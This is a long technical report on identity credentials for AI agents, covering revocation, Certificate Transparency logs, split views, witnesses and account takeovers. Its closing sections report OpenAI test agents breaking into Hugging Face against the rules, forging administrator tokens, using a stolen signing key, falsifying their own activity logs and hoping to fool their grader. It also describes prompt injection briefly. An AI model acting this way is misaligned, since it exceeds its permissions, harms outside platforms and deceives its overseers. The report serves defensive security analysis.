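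CAs should explain to judges why the deadlines exist. Naming customers is harder to justify, because Alegeus had done nothing wrong and had no other way to appeal. A wrongful revocation could hurt a business even more if agents handled all its orders and payments. For agents, it would be better to treat stolen keys and accusations of misconduct differently. If a key is stolen, the credential should be revoked immediately and permanently, and the honest holder will want this. An accusation of misconduct could instead lead to a suspension, with a stated reason and a short deadline for the holder to reply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* already includes a suspended state.

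An issuer of short-lived credentials can still shut out an agent by declining to renew its credential. The refusal doesn't appear on a revocation list, and the agent's owner may not learn the reason. A court could also do less about a refusal than about a revocation, because it would have to order the issuer to sign new credentials rather than just leave an old one in place. Issuers should therefore have to record and explain refusals to renew as they would revocations.

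### When renewal fails

The shorter a credential's lifetime, the less time there is to fix a failed renewal before the agent stops working. Certbot, a popular program for renewing web certificates, normally starts when a third of the lifetime is left. For certificates that last less than ten days, it starts at the halfway point, according to Slashdot's *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs*. That leaves almost 16 days to fix a failed renewal of a 47-day certificate and 80 hours for a 160-hour certificate, which is enough to cover an ordinary weekend. An hour-long credential renewed at the halfway point would leave only 30 minutes.

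Shorter lifetimes also mean more renewals that can fail. An agent with hour-long credentials would renew about 17,500 times a year, compared with about 110 times for a 160-hour certificate. If one renewal in 100,000 failed and nobody repaired it in time, a company with a thousand agents would have about 175 outages a year with the hour-long credentials and about one with the longer certificates. Ganiuly and colleagues note that renewals on hosting platforms can fail silently, so the owner may find out only when the agent stops. McPherrin says six-day certificates remain optional because not all customers have full automation.

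A company can reduce the risk with a second issuer and an alarm that goes off at the first failed renewal. It should not let verifiers accept expired credentials during an outage, because a thief could then cause an outage to keep using a stolen key.

### What would settle the choice

Short-lived credentials are probably the better default inside one company, where the platform renews them automatically. A public agent such as the supplier's could use a six-day certificate, with a revocation list that payers check locally. For a $50,000 payment, the payer could also request the credential's current status and wait if no answer comes, since an hour's delay does far less harm than a fraud.

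Whether lifetimes should shrink further depends on numbers nobody has published for agents. An issuer could measure R by revoking a test credential without warning and recording when each gateway stopped accepting it. It could also block a test agent's renewal and see how quickly staff noticed. Detection time is harder to measure, because companies would have to report when a theft happened as well as when they found it. If most companies take weeks to notice, as many website owners took weeks to act after Heartbleed, faster revocation will achieve little and shorter lifetimes are worth the extra outages. If monitoring catches most thefts within minutes, the money would be better spent on getting revocations to every gateway.

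## Whether a public log catches false credentials

Nobody can revoke a false credential until they know it exists. If a CA wrongly signs a certificate for invoices.supplier.example and gives it to a fraudster, the supplier isn't involved and sees nothing unusual on its own systems. In 2011, the owners of some of the best-known websites were in this position for weeks.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

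DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a joint venture of notaries. Browsers everywhere accepted its certificates, and the Dutch government relied on them for its online services. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, reports that an independent auditor checked the company every year.

Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security firm Fox-IT, reconstruct the events of that summer:

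- 17 June: an intruder gets into DigiNotar's public web servers.
- 1 July: the intruder reaches the part of the network that contains the CA servers.
- 10 July: the intruder produces the first false certificates.
- 19 July: DigiNotar repairs a routine daily check that had stopped working. The check finds certificates that don't match the company's records. DigiNotar revokes the ones it can find and by the end of the month believes the trouble is over.
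- August: somebody uses a false certificate that covers all of Google's subdomains to intercept traffic in Iran, most likely by planting false answers in DNS servers.
- 28 August: a Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a Google help forum and asks about it. DigiNotar revokes the certificate the next day.

The attack reached 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, because several people can share an address. Fox-IT could count the addresses because browsers that received the false certificate checked its status with DigiNotar's OCSP server, which recorded the requests. Browsers that check revocations locally, as many now do, would not create these records.

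The warning came from Chrome, because Google had given the browser a list of the keys it expected its own sites to use, and DigiNotar's were not on it. Few other websites had this protection. The intruder had also made certificates for Facebook, Skype, Twitter, the CIA and Mossad, and an ordinary browser would have accepted them.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but warned that there could be more. The intruder had controlled all eight of DigiNotar's CA servers, which also held most of its log files, and had deleted or altered database records on them. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), explains that the Google certificate's serial number was missing from the CA system's records. DigiNotar's OCSP server made this worse because it normally answered "good" when a browser asked about an unknown serial number. On 1 September, Fox-IT had the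 server changed to reject all unknown numbers.

If Google had asked DigiNotar in July for a list of its Google certificates, it could have received an honest but incomplete answer, and nobody else had a list to compare it with. Because no one could tell how many false certificates existed, the Dutch government and most browser makers stopped trusting any of DigiNotar's certificates. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

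### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs that a certificate authority (CA) can't edit. Laurie, Langley and Kasper, then at Google, set out the first version in *Certificate Transparency* (2013). Anyone can read a log or submit a certificate to it. Each submission must include a chain of signatures leading to a CA the log accepts, which keeps out junk and shows who is responsible for the certificate. The log's operator doesn't check whether the domain's owner wanted the certificate.

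The designers wanted each certificate to carry evidence that it was in a log, but a log can't record a certificate that doesn't exist yet. They solved this with a precertificate, a draft that contains everything except the evidence:

1. The CA prepares the certificate, adds a marker that makes browsers reject it, and signs the result. This is the precertificate. If the CA should not have signed it, the rules treat the mistake as seriously as a false final certificate.
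2. The CA sends the precertificate to one or more logs.
3. Each log checks the chain of signatures and immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp. With this timestamp, the operator commits to adding the entry within a fixed time, the maximum merge delay.
4. The CA removes the marker, inserts the timestamps and signs the final certificate.
5. The log adds the entry to its public record and signs a short summary of the whole record, called a signed tree head.
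6. A browser that enforces the system rejects a certificate without valid timestamps. Chrome and Safari require timestamps from at least two logs.

Web certificate logs have commonly had a merge delay of 24 hours, which is the longest a log may take to publish a certificate after issuing a signed timestamp for it. A fraudster could therefore use a false certificate for up to a day before any monitor could see it. If the certificate never appears in the log, the signed timestamp is evidence that the log's operator broke the rules.

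If an intruder like DigiNotar's issued a false certificate under this system, Chrome would reject it unless it was logged, and logging it would make it visible to Google.

### The mathematics of the log

Readers need to check that an entry is in the log and that the operator hasn't altered older ones, without downloading billions of entries. Logs make this possible with a Merkle tree, a structure built using a hash function. These logs use SHA-256, which turns any data into a 32-byte value. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same one.

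The log first hashes each entry d to get a leaf. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one value remains, the root:

leaf(d) = SHA-256(0x00 || d)

node(x, y) = SHA-256(0x01 || x || y)

The sign || means that one string follows another. The first byte, 0x00 or 0x01, distinguishes leaves from nodes. Without it, someone could present the pair of hashes inside a node as a log entry and get a valid proof for an entry that nobody submitted.

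If the number of entries n is not a power of two, the log splits the list at k, the largest power of two smaller than n:

root(first n entries) = node(root(first k entries), root(remaining n − k entries))

Seven entries, for example, split into four and three. The root of a single entry is its leaf.

A log with eight entries, d0 to d7, has the following tree. L5 is the leaf for d5, and N45 covers d4 and d5.

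| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Root | R8 = node(N03, N47) |
| Groups of four | N03 = node(N01, N23); N47 = node(N45, N67) |
| Pairs | N01 = node(L0, L1); N23 = node(L2, L3); N45 = node(L4, L5); N67 = node(L6, L7) |
| Leaves | L0, L1, L2, L3, L4, L5, L6, L7 |

Suppose d5 is the certificate for invoices.supplier.example, and the payer wants to confirm that the log contains it. The payer has the certificate and the signed root. The log supplies an inclusion proof of three hashes: L4, N67 and N03. The payer then does four calculations:

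1. L5 = leaf(d5)
2. N45 = node(L4, L5)
3. N47 = node(N45, N67)
4. R8 = node(N03, N47)

If the last value equals the signed root, the certificate is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, because 2 to the power of 30 is slightly more than a billion.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the root R6 = node(N03, N45) when the log had six entries. The log now supplies N03, N45 and N67. The monitor recalculates R6 from the first two and compares it with the saved value, then calculates node(N03, node(N45, N67)) and compares it with the new root, R8. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered d2, N03 would be different, and no single value for N03 could produce both roots. A consistency proof for n entries needs at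 most ⌈log2(n)⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 31 for a billion entries.

A public log provides valid inclusion proofs for false certificates as well as genuine ones. These proofs show only that a certificate is in the log, so someone who knows which certificates the supplier ordered still has to read the log to find the false ones.

### Recording, noticing and acting

In September 2015, Google found in the public logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Staff at Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, had created it during a test. Chrome already required certificates of this class, the strictest, to be logged.

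Symantec first reported 23 test certificates of this kind. Google said its engineers found several more after a few minutes of searching the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. The logs let outsiders correct the CA's count, which they had no way to do after the DigiNotar break-in. The episode counted against Symantec when browsers later decided to distrust it.

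The logs worked much less well for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission. They were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after someone reported them on a public mailing list. Windows trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

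Cloudflare runs certificate logs and offers customers alerts about new entries. It explained that its alerts didn't cover certificates for IP addresses, and that it received too many alerts about its own domains to filter them properly. A small supplier is unlikely to do better without help.

| Case | Could outsiders see the certificates? | Time until an outsider noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
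| DigiNotar's Google certificate | No | 49 days | A Gmail user, from a browser warning |
| Symantec's Google certificate | Yes | A few days | Google, from the logs |
| Fina's first 1.1.1.1 certificate | Yes | More than 18 months | A member of the public, from the logs |

A log records a false certificate, but somebody must also notice it and then get it revoked or blocked. Detection failed in the Fina case. Revocation can fail too, as the missed deadlines at Let's Encrypt and DigiCert show. Laurie and colleagues leave revocation and blocking to what they call "existing business mechanisms".

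Most domain owners need a monitoring service, because reading the logs takes too much work. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that watching the smallest sufficient set of logs meant processing about five million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. It also compared five monitoring services on about three million certificates for 6,000 websites. None could guarantee a complete list of a domain's certificates, so a supplier that gets no alert can't be sure there was nothing to report. For some domains, even all five lists together were probably incomplete.

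The volume of log entries has grown since, and shorter certificate lifetimes will add to it. A website that replaces a 200-day certificate with 47-day ones creates more than four times as many entries. Let's Encrypt and others have moved to a newer type of log that stores the tree as ordinary files, which are cheaper to serve. Logs can also break by accident. In 2021, a single wrong bit in DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log left its contents inconsistent with its signed root. Monitors noticed, but the operator couldn't simply correct the entry, and the log had to stop accepting new entries.

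An IETF working group is developing a more thorough change for the web, in which each CA keeps a log of everything it issues. Outside parties check the log and sign it, and a certificate consists of these signatures and an inclusion proof. A certificate could not exist before its log entry, so the day-long gap would disappear, but somebody would still have to read the entries to find false ones.

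### When a log shows two histories

A dishonest operator can keep two trees, an attack called a split view. The operator shows the payer a tree in which d5 is a false certificate for the supplier's agent, and shows everyone else a tree in which d5 is harmless. The payer's inclusion proof is correct, and the supplier's monitor sees a log that grows without alteration. This defeats the purpose of a public log, because the monitor never sees the false certificate.

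If a log shows the payer and the monitor different views, they could discover this by comparing the roots they received, but they normally have no contact with each other. Laurie and colleagues thought in 2013 that such comparisons would remove the need to trust logs blindly. The later *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, however, states that a log can get around the checks by showing different views to different clients, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Requiring timestamps from two logs helps, because an attacker then needs two dishonest operators.

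A better remedy is a witness, an outside party that stores the last root it saw from a log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new root and a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof before signing the new root, and it never signs two roots that contradict each other. Verifiers reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures.

Requiring more signatures makes it harder for the operator to show two histories. If there are n witnesses and a verifier requires k signatures, any two sets of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members, and the operator needs every shared witness to cheat. With five witnesses, one dishonest witness could be enough if verifiers require three signatures, but the operator would need three if they require four. Requiring four would also make the log stop working for verifiers whenever two witnesses were offline.

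Witnesses don't check whether a log's entries are true, so if an intruder at a CA puts a false certificate into an honest log, every witness will sign the resulting root.

### The logs proposed for agents

Three proposals for agent logs use the Merkle tree from Certificate Transparency. ANS records registrations and later status changes. AGTP-LOG is part of the Agent Transfer Protocol, a proposed way for agents to communicate. It records when a company's "governance platform" creates, suspends, reinstates, retires or revokes an agent. Merkle Tree Agent Certificates (MTAC) combine the log with the credential, much as the new web design does.

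| | ANS (April draft) | AGTP-LOG | MTAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries? | Registration authorities | Only the platform that runs the log | The CA that runs the log |
| Can outsiders read all entries? | Yes, in a public deployment | The draft defines no way to do so | No |
| Independent witnesses? | None, but the log's root goes to an outside ledger | Left to a later version | A witness with a separate key, which the CA's own operator may run |

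None of the three requires an independently run witness. ANS comes closest to a substitute, because its outside ledger puts the log's roots in a single public order. A payer could compare the root it received with the one on the ledger and detect a split view. But the verification steps that Courtney and colleagues list don't include this comparison, so a payer that follows them would accept any root with the log's signature. ANS avoids the web's long merge delay, since it aims to record a typical event within half a second. It also has a working public log, according to the MTAC draft.

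Hood (2026), in *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol*, stresses that an agent can't forge its own record, because the platform signs the entries with a key the agent doesn't have. This is useful if an agent misbehaves. But Certificate Transparency exists to check on issuers, and here the issuer writes the log. An intruder who took over the platform, as one took over DigiNotar, could sign entries for false agents. Hood acknowledges this risk and the risk of split views, and recommends witnesses once a later version specifies them.

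On the web, a researcher who finds a suspicious certificate outside the logs can submit it to one. The AGTP-LOG draft forbids submissions from outsiders. Log entries are meant to be public, but the draft defines no operation for retrieving them. A monitor could therefore confirm that entries had only been added, but could not see whether any of them listed a false agent under the supplier's name.

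AGTP-LOG also has the kind of circular dependency that precertificates solve. An agent's identifier is the hash of its founding document. The draft requires the log entry to contain that hash, but it also requires the platform to put the log's receipt into the document before calculating the hash. The platform would therefore need to know the hash before it could finish the document being hashed. A later version could fix this by leaving the receipt out of the calculation, as Certificate Transparency does with its timestamps. The May 2026 version expired on 27 November.

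Burls (2026) writes in *Merkle Tree Agent Certificates (MTAC)* that the witness protects against a thief who steals only the CA's key, and that it can reveal missing batches of credentials. It does not prevent split views. Burls writes that MTAC would need an independent witness and a way to list the entries to do that, and the draft specifies neither. The version of the verification software that Burls describes doesn't check the witness's signature.

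Burls mentions another system, CIRISVerify, that requires signatures from several witnesses with separate keys. Separate keys help against theft, but if one company holds all the keys, it can still sign two different versions of the log's history. A payer should ask who runs the witnesses and whether any of them would lose business by exposing the log's operator.

The missing reading function is a bigger problem for the supplier than the missing witnesses. Under AGTP-LOG or MTAC as written, the supplier could not find a false agent in the log even if the log were run honestly. ANS would let the supplier find one, if it or a monitoring service looked.

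A monitor would have to search for similar names to catch look-alike domains as well, which produces more false alarms. A fraudster who steals the agent's private key doesn't need a new credential, so no new entry appears in the log.

### Volume, exposure and permanence

*ANS*, a set of GoDaddy slides (Bladel, 2026), gives an estimate of more than a billion agents on the internet by 2030, compared with about 350 million registered domains today. GoDaddy has reason to favour a high estimate. If a billion agents each changed version once a week, ANS logs would receive about 1,650 entries a second.

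Logging every short-lived agent would be far harder. Suppose a million agents are running at any moment and each runs for ten seconds. A log of them all would gain 100,000 entries a second, or 8.6 billion a day. The proofs would hardly grow, since 34 hashes cover a full day's entries. But a monitor has to read every entry, which at one kilobyte each would be 8.6 terabytes a day, about 300 times the amount that Li and colleagues found impractical for ordinary domain owners. Alerts would also arrive after the agent had stopped running.

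MTAC reduces the issuer's work by signing a whole batch at once. This matters because its signatures, designed to withstand quantum computers, are 3,309 bytes each, compared with 64 for the type ANS uses by default. For a batch of a million agents, the CA makes one signature, and each agent gets a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. But an agent must wait until the batch closes, so batches suit agents that run for hours better than agents that run for seconds.

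A public log also reveals names. Attackers already read certificate logs to find new servers, sometimes before their owners have finished setting them up. An agent name like acquisitions.supplier.example could reveal a planned purchase to a competitor. On the web, a company can hide individual names behind one certificate for all its subdomains, but an ANS entry always contains the agent's full name and version number. An attacker who knew of a flaw in version 1.5.0 could search the log for every company that still had that version registered as active.

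Courtney and colleagues' design lets a company run ANS privately on its own network or share it with selected partners. This hides the names from competitors and attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes. The arrangement makes sense for agents that never deal with strangers.

Nobody can remove an entry from these logs without breaking the proofs, which is a problem when the entry contains personal data. MTAC's sample credential identifies the agent's sponsor by email address, and AGTP-LOG lets the platform give a written reason when it suspends or revokes an agent. If a platform wrongly wrote "fraud", a later entry could reinstate the agent, but the accusation would stay in the log. Using a fixed list of neutral reasons and keeping the details elsewhere would be safer.

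A log could instead contain only a hash of the personal data combined with a random value. If the operator later deleted the data and the random value, the remaining hash would reveal practically nothing. But monitors couldn't read the hashed data. A supplier looking for false agents needs to see names, so this method suits details such as an email address better than the agent's name.

### What to put in the log

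A company doesn't have to log every credential. Suppose it changes its signing key twice a year and has 1,000 agents, each of which changes version once a week, renews its one-hour credential every half hour, and takes 500 actions a day.

| What the log records | Entries per year | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuers' keys | 2 | A signing key that the company never approved | False credentials signed with a genuine key |
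| Agent versions | 52,000 | An agent that nobody at the company registered | Extra credentials for a registered agent |
| Every credential | About 17.5 million | A credential that no known agent requested | Misuse of a genuine credential |
| Every action | About 182 million | An invoice that the supplier has no record of sending | Actions that nobody records |

For workload identity, a public log probably needs to contain only the issuer's keys. The company can keep a private log of individual credentials on a different machine from the one that issues them. DigiNotar discovered its break-in through a daily comparison of its certificates with its office records, although the check was not working when the first false certificates appeared.

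A public log of keys alone would not have exposed the false DigiNotar certificates, because the intruder signed them with the certificate authority's genuine keys. Agents that send invoices to strangers therefore also need a log of registrations or credentials.

Logging actions addresses a different question, which is what an agent did with a valid credential. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To get a refund, the user has to show which of the three agents made the mistake.

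Under the proposal, the user's software records the request, each agent records its decisions and what it passed on, and the airline records the booking. A shared reference number links the records. An entry in a transparency log is optional. Ideally, an agent's records are stored separately from the agent, because an agent's own account can't settle a dispute with an outsider.

This would help the supplier if a thief had its key, because the payer would have a record of an invoice that was missing from the supplier's records. But somebody would have to compare the two companies' records before the payment went out, and Kühlewind and Birkholz designed the system for investigations after the event. A record of every action would also expose far more than a list of names. Companies should keep such records private and publish at most their hashes, which would still let them prove later that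 nobody had changed the records.

### Key transparency

Messaging services have a similar problem. If WhatsApp gave a user a false key for a friend, it could read messages meant for that friend. *Key Transparency Protocol* (Linker, 2025), an IETF draft, describes a way to distribute such keys that either prevents interference or detects it promptly. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage already use systems of this type.

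The service keeps a tree that links each name to its current key. It uses a secret key to calculate each name's position in the tree, and it can prove to anyone who asks about a name that the position is correct. Outsiders can't read the names in the tree, so a competitor who doesn't already know an agent's name can't find it by browsing. The owner's software regularly looks up the agent's name and raises an alarm if it finds a key it doesn't recognise.

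If this design were applied to agents, the supplier's software might check its invoicing agent's entry every hour, and the payer would look up the same entry before it paid. An owner would no longer have to read billions of entries to find its own. The service could still create a split view by showing the owner one key and the payer another, so this design needs witnesses too. The service would also learn which agents a payer looked up.

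The main drawback of key transparency is that it relies almost entirely on the owner to catch false credentials. A stranger found the 1.1.1.1 certificates while Cloudflare's alerts failed, and Google found Symantec certificates for other people's domains. Neither discovery would have been likely in a system that hides its entries, and nobody could search such a system for look-alike names. An open log is therefore better for a business agent that wants customers to find it, while key transparency is better for a personal assistant, whose owner gains little from a public listing and whose software can do the checking.

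### What would settle the matter

Nobody has measured how quickly the owners of agents would notice a false registration. A registration authority could test this by entering harmless false registrations, at random times over a year, under the names of companies that agree to take part. It would record when each entry became visible, when a monitor sent an alert, when a person responded and when verifiers began to reject the credential. The test should include small suppliers, since testing only large companies with security teams would make the results look too good.

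Payers could immediately use data on how quickly owners notice false credentials in the log. If nine in ten owners noticed within two days, a payer could wait two days before sending $50,000 to an agent with a newly logged credential. If most owners never noticed, waiting would achieve little, and money would be better spent on monitoring services that cover every agent by default.

Split views need a separate test. The operator of a trial log could deliberately show different histories to two groups of volunteers and see whether anyone noticed. Under the current drafts, probably nobody would. If the same deception failed against verifiers that required signatures from independent witnesses, that would be a good reason to make such witnesses compulsory for agent logs.

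## When an attacker takes over a valid identity

When a thief copies the private key of the supplier's invoicing agent, the issuer has made no mistake. It certified a key that the supplier really held, and the thief now holds that key too.

Issuers check control at one moment, and an attacker can gain control at any later one. There are four main routes:

- Control of the name's DNS: the attacker gains the power to change the domain's records, often through its registrar, and can then pass a CA's domain check just as the owner would.
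- Theft of a key or token: the attacker copies the secret and uses it elsewhere.
- Abuse of account recovery: the attacker convinces a registrar, host or login service that the real holder has lost access, and the service hands over the account. Attackers who buy expired email domains to reset passwords use this route.
- Manipulation of the agent: the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. The key stays on the supplier's server, and the supplier's own agent signs the false invoice.

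Of these, control of the DNS is the one that usually leaves a new certificate in the public logs.

### Hijacked domains with valid certificates

In late 2018, attackers changed the DNS records of more than 50 companies and government agencies, mainly in the Middle East. Krebs on Security (2019) reconstructed the campaign from databases of past DNS changes. The targets included Iraq's national security adviser and the mail server of Egypt's foreign ministry. The attackers pointed the domains at their own servers and obtained certificates from Comodo or Let's Encrypt, sometimes within hours. They could then read the passwords of people who logged in over what looked like a secure connection.

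Some of the attackers got in through registrars, which use a protocol called EPP to tell registries about changes to a domain. The attackers phished the EPP credentials of the registrar used by Packet Clearing House (PCH), a non-profit that helps run the DNS for more than 500 domain endings. With those credentials, they could send instructions that the registries accepted as the registrar's own.

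The attackers hijacked PCH's systems four times between 13 December and 2 January, for about an hour each time. PCH paid three commercial services to monitor its DNS, and all three missed every hijack. Some such services check only once a day. Three services each checking once a day, at unrelated times, would have had about a 40% chance of catching at least one of the four hijacks. PCH now checks its own records several times an hour.

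DNSSEC gave only partial protection. At Netnod, a Swedish DNS provider, the attackers used their access to the registrar to turn DNSSEC off long enough to get certificates for two mail servers. They turned it back on, then forgot to turn it off again before trying to divert the mail, so the diversion largely failed. DNSSEC also protected most of PCH's staff, but the attackers stole two travelling employees' email passwords because hotel networks made the employees' phones use the hotels' DNS servers.

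Adamitis, Maynor and colleagues of the security group Cisco Talos describe a campaign called Sea Turtle that compromised at least 40 organisations in 13 countries between January 2017 and early 2019. They consider it separate from the campaign that Krebs on Security investigated, though both accounts include the hijack of Netnod. The attackers often got a certificate from a different CA than the one the victim normally used, and visitors still saw the padlock. A log monitor configured with the victim's usual CA could have detected the difference. The group continued its attacks after the publicity, and a Cisco Talos follow-up lists the registry for a country's domain ending among the later victims.

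Netnod learned of its hijack on 2 January 2019 through an international security partnership. On 22 January, CISA (2019), the US cybersecurity agency, announced an emergency directive after the tampering had affected several federal agencies' domains. CISA advises organisations to watch the certificate logs for certificates they didn't request. The logs are also useful long after an attack. *Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking* (Akiwate, Sommese and colleagues, 2022) combined them with old DNS records and scans of the internet, and found victims that earlier reports had not named.

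An attacker who controls a domain's DNS for an hour could do more damage under ANS than on the web. The attacker could pass the registration authority's domain check and register a new version of the supplier's invoicing agent. The supplier could then lose its genuine registration under the April draft's conflict rule, as with a lapsed domain. The Silver check wouldn't necessarily help, because it depends on DNSSEC, which an attacker with access to the registrar can turn off.

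### The jabber.ru interception

On 16 October 2023, an administrator of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, got a warning about an expired certificate, although every certificate on the server was up to date. ValdikSS (2023), a pseudonymous researcher who helped to investigate, found that someone had redirected the server's traffic inside the networks of its hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode. The interceptor had obtained separate certificates from Let's Encrypt, and the warning appeared because one of them had expired.

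The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the interception may have begun on 18 April, though the investigators could confirm only 90 days of it. ValdikSS believes a government ordered the hosting companies to set it up. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* considers Germany the likely source, alone or with other states. Both infer this from where the redirection took place.

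Let's Encrypt's repeated domain checks help only when the attacker controls some but not all of the paths to the server. Here, the interceptor sat directly in front of the server and could answer every check. A log monitor could have alerted the operators when Let's Encrypt issued the certificates, months before the warning.

A domain owner can also publish a DNS record that allows only one account at one CA to obtain certificates. The record would have blocked this attack at CAs that honour it, as long as the interceptor couldn't also alter the DNS. It would not have protected the ministries hijacked in 2018, because their attackers could have changed the record.

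### Tokens stolen from a chat agent

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It held OAuth tokens for other systems, such as the companies' customer records at Salesforce, so that it could send them information from its chats. In 2025, somebody stole the tokens. The Record reports that Drift's owner, Salesloft, traced the break-in to one of its accounts on GitHub, a site for storing code, and that the attacker had access to the account from March to June.

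*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the attacker used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that would give access to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

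On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens for Salesforce, 12 days after the first known misuse. Drift's tokens for other services remained valid. The attacker had used some of these to read email on 9 August, but Google confirmed this only on 28 August and then revoked them. Detection and delivery (D + R in the exposure formula from the discussion of revocation) took 12 days for the Salesforce tokens and about 19 for the email tokens. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft's first notice asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the token theft.

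Joshua Wright of the security firm Counter Hack, quoted by Krebs on Security, explains that attacks like this often go unnoticed because the attacker uses only the access the real user already has. Still, some requests looked suspicious because they came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates, or from a program that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". A chat agent normally calls from its provider's servers, so a rule accepting Drift's tokens only from those servers would have rejected the Tor requests.

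### Every agent on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz reports that its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in its public code. The founder had an AI write the whole site, and the database lacked the rules that normally make such a key harmless.

Anyone with the key could read 1.5 million agents' login tokens and take over any of their accounts, including one with a reputation score above 500,000. The database also contained tokens for claiming ownership of agents, and private messages in which agents had shared working keys for other services. Wiz reported the problem on 31 January 2026, and Moltbook fixed it in under three hours. Another researcher found the problem independently, but neither discovery shows whether a criminal had found it first.

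The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes such a token as effectively an agent's proof of identity. Even before the leak, it proved very little on Moltbook. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and the site could not tell an agent from a person running a script.

Moltbook's first fix stopped outsiders from reading the tokens but still let them edit posts, which Wiz demonstrated by changing one. An attacker could have used the leaked database key to put hidden instructions into posts that thousands of agents read, and so manipulate agents whose own tokens were safe.

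### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. The case is relevant here because the agents took over other people's identities and it took days to find out whose agents they were, although no outside attacker had taken over the agents themselves.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and hoped to learn how to fool the program they thought would check their work. Two staff members of the evaluation group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research carried out the investigation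 at OpenAI's offices.

On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14 in its technical report. The next day, agents uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal files, and later ran their own code on those servers.

Messages from other agents helped the attack spread. In the main phase, over 90% of the 533 agents on the message board joined in. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was not allowed but wanted to help their peers and expected the results to be useful. Wijk and colleagues add that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The attack shows how quickly text from other agents can redirect hundreds of them, although it differs from ordinary prompt injection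 because the agents already had a similar goal.

### What an agent ID would have added

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion when an AI system that sorts its security alerts connected several of them. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on more than 17,000 recorded events, but Hugging Face could not name the attacker or the model. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

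OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, after an alert about separate activity on its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had turned up the same account and an OpenAI server name. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI made its findings public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

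If every request had carried an ID that named OpenAI as the operator, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on 11 July, while the attack was still growing. A version number would have identified the two models involved, and an instance number would have helped separate the work of 700 agents. Hadfield and colleagues are therefore right that IDs could speed up an investigation like this one.

But the ID probably wouldn't have reached Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't intend these agents to have open access to the internet, so it had no reason to give them public identities. The agents also sent some of their traffic through other organisations' systems, including a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. An ID that OpenAI's network attached to outgoing requests would probably have been lost there. And the agents logged in with real Hugging Face users' credentials, so the credentials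 were valid but identified those users instead of the agents.

Hugging Face could have required an agent ID for uploads, but the agents could have posed as people. Even a genuine ID might not have made Hugging Face suspicious, since it would have named a well-known company that was already a customer. An ID also wouldn't have removed the exposed credentials from the internet or fixed the flaws in Hugging Face's servers.

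The agents also attacked the systems that issue and record identities. In June, some of them exchanged a forged token for a genuine one with administrator rights at OpenAI's software store. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a stolen signing key among files left by earlier agents and used it to make themselves new administrator tokens.

OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the store, so the login couldn't show which agent had acted. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, in what appeared to be small tests. After some agents impersonated others on the message board, the agents developed a way to sign their messages.

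### Defences when nobody is watching

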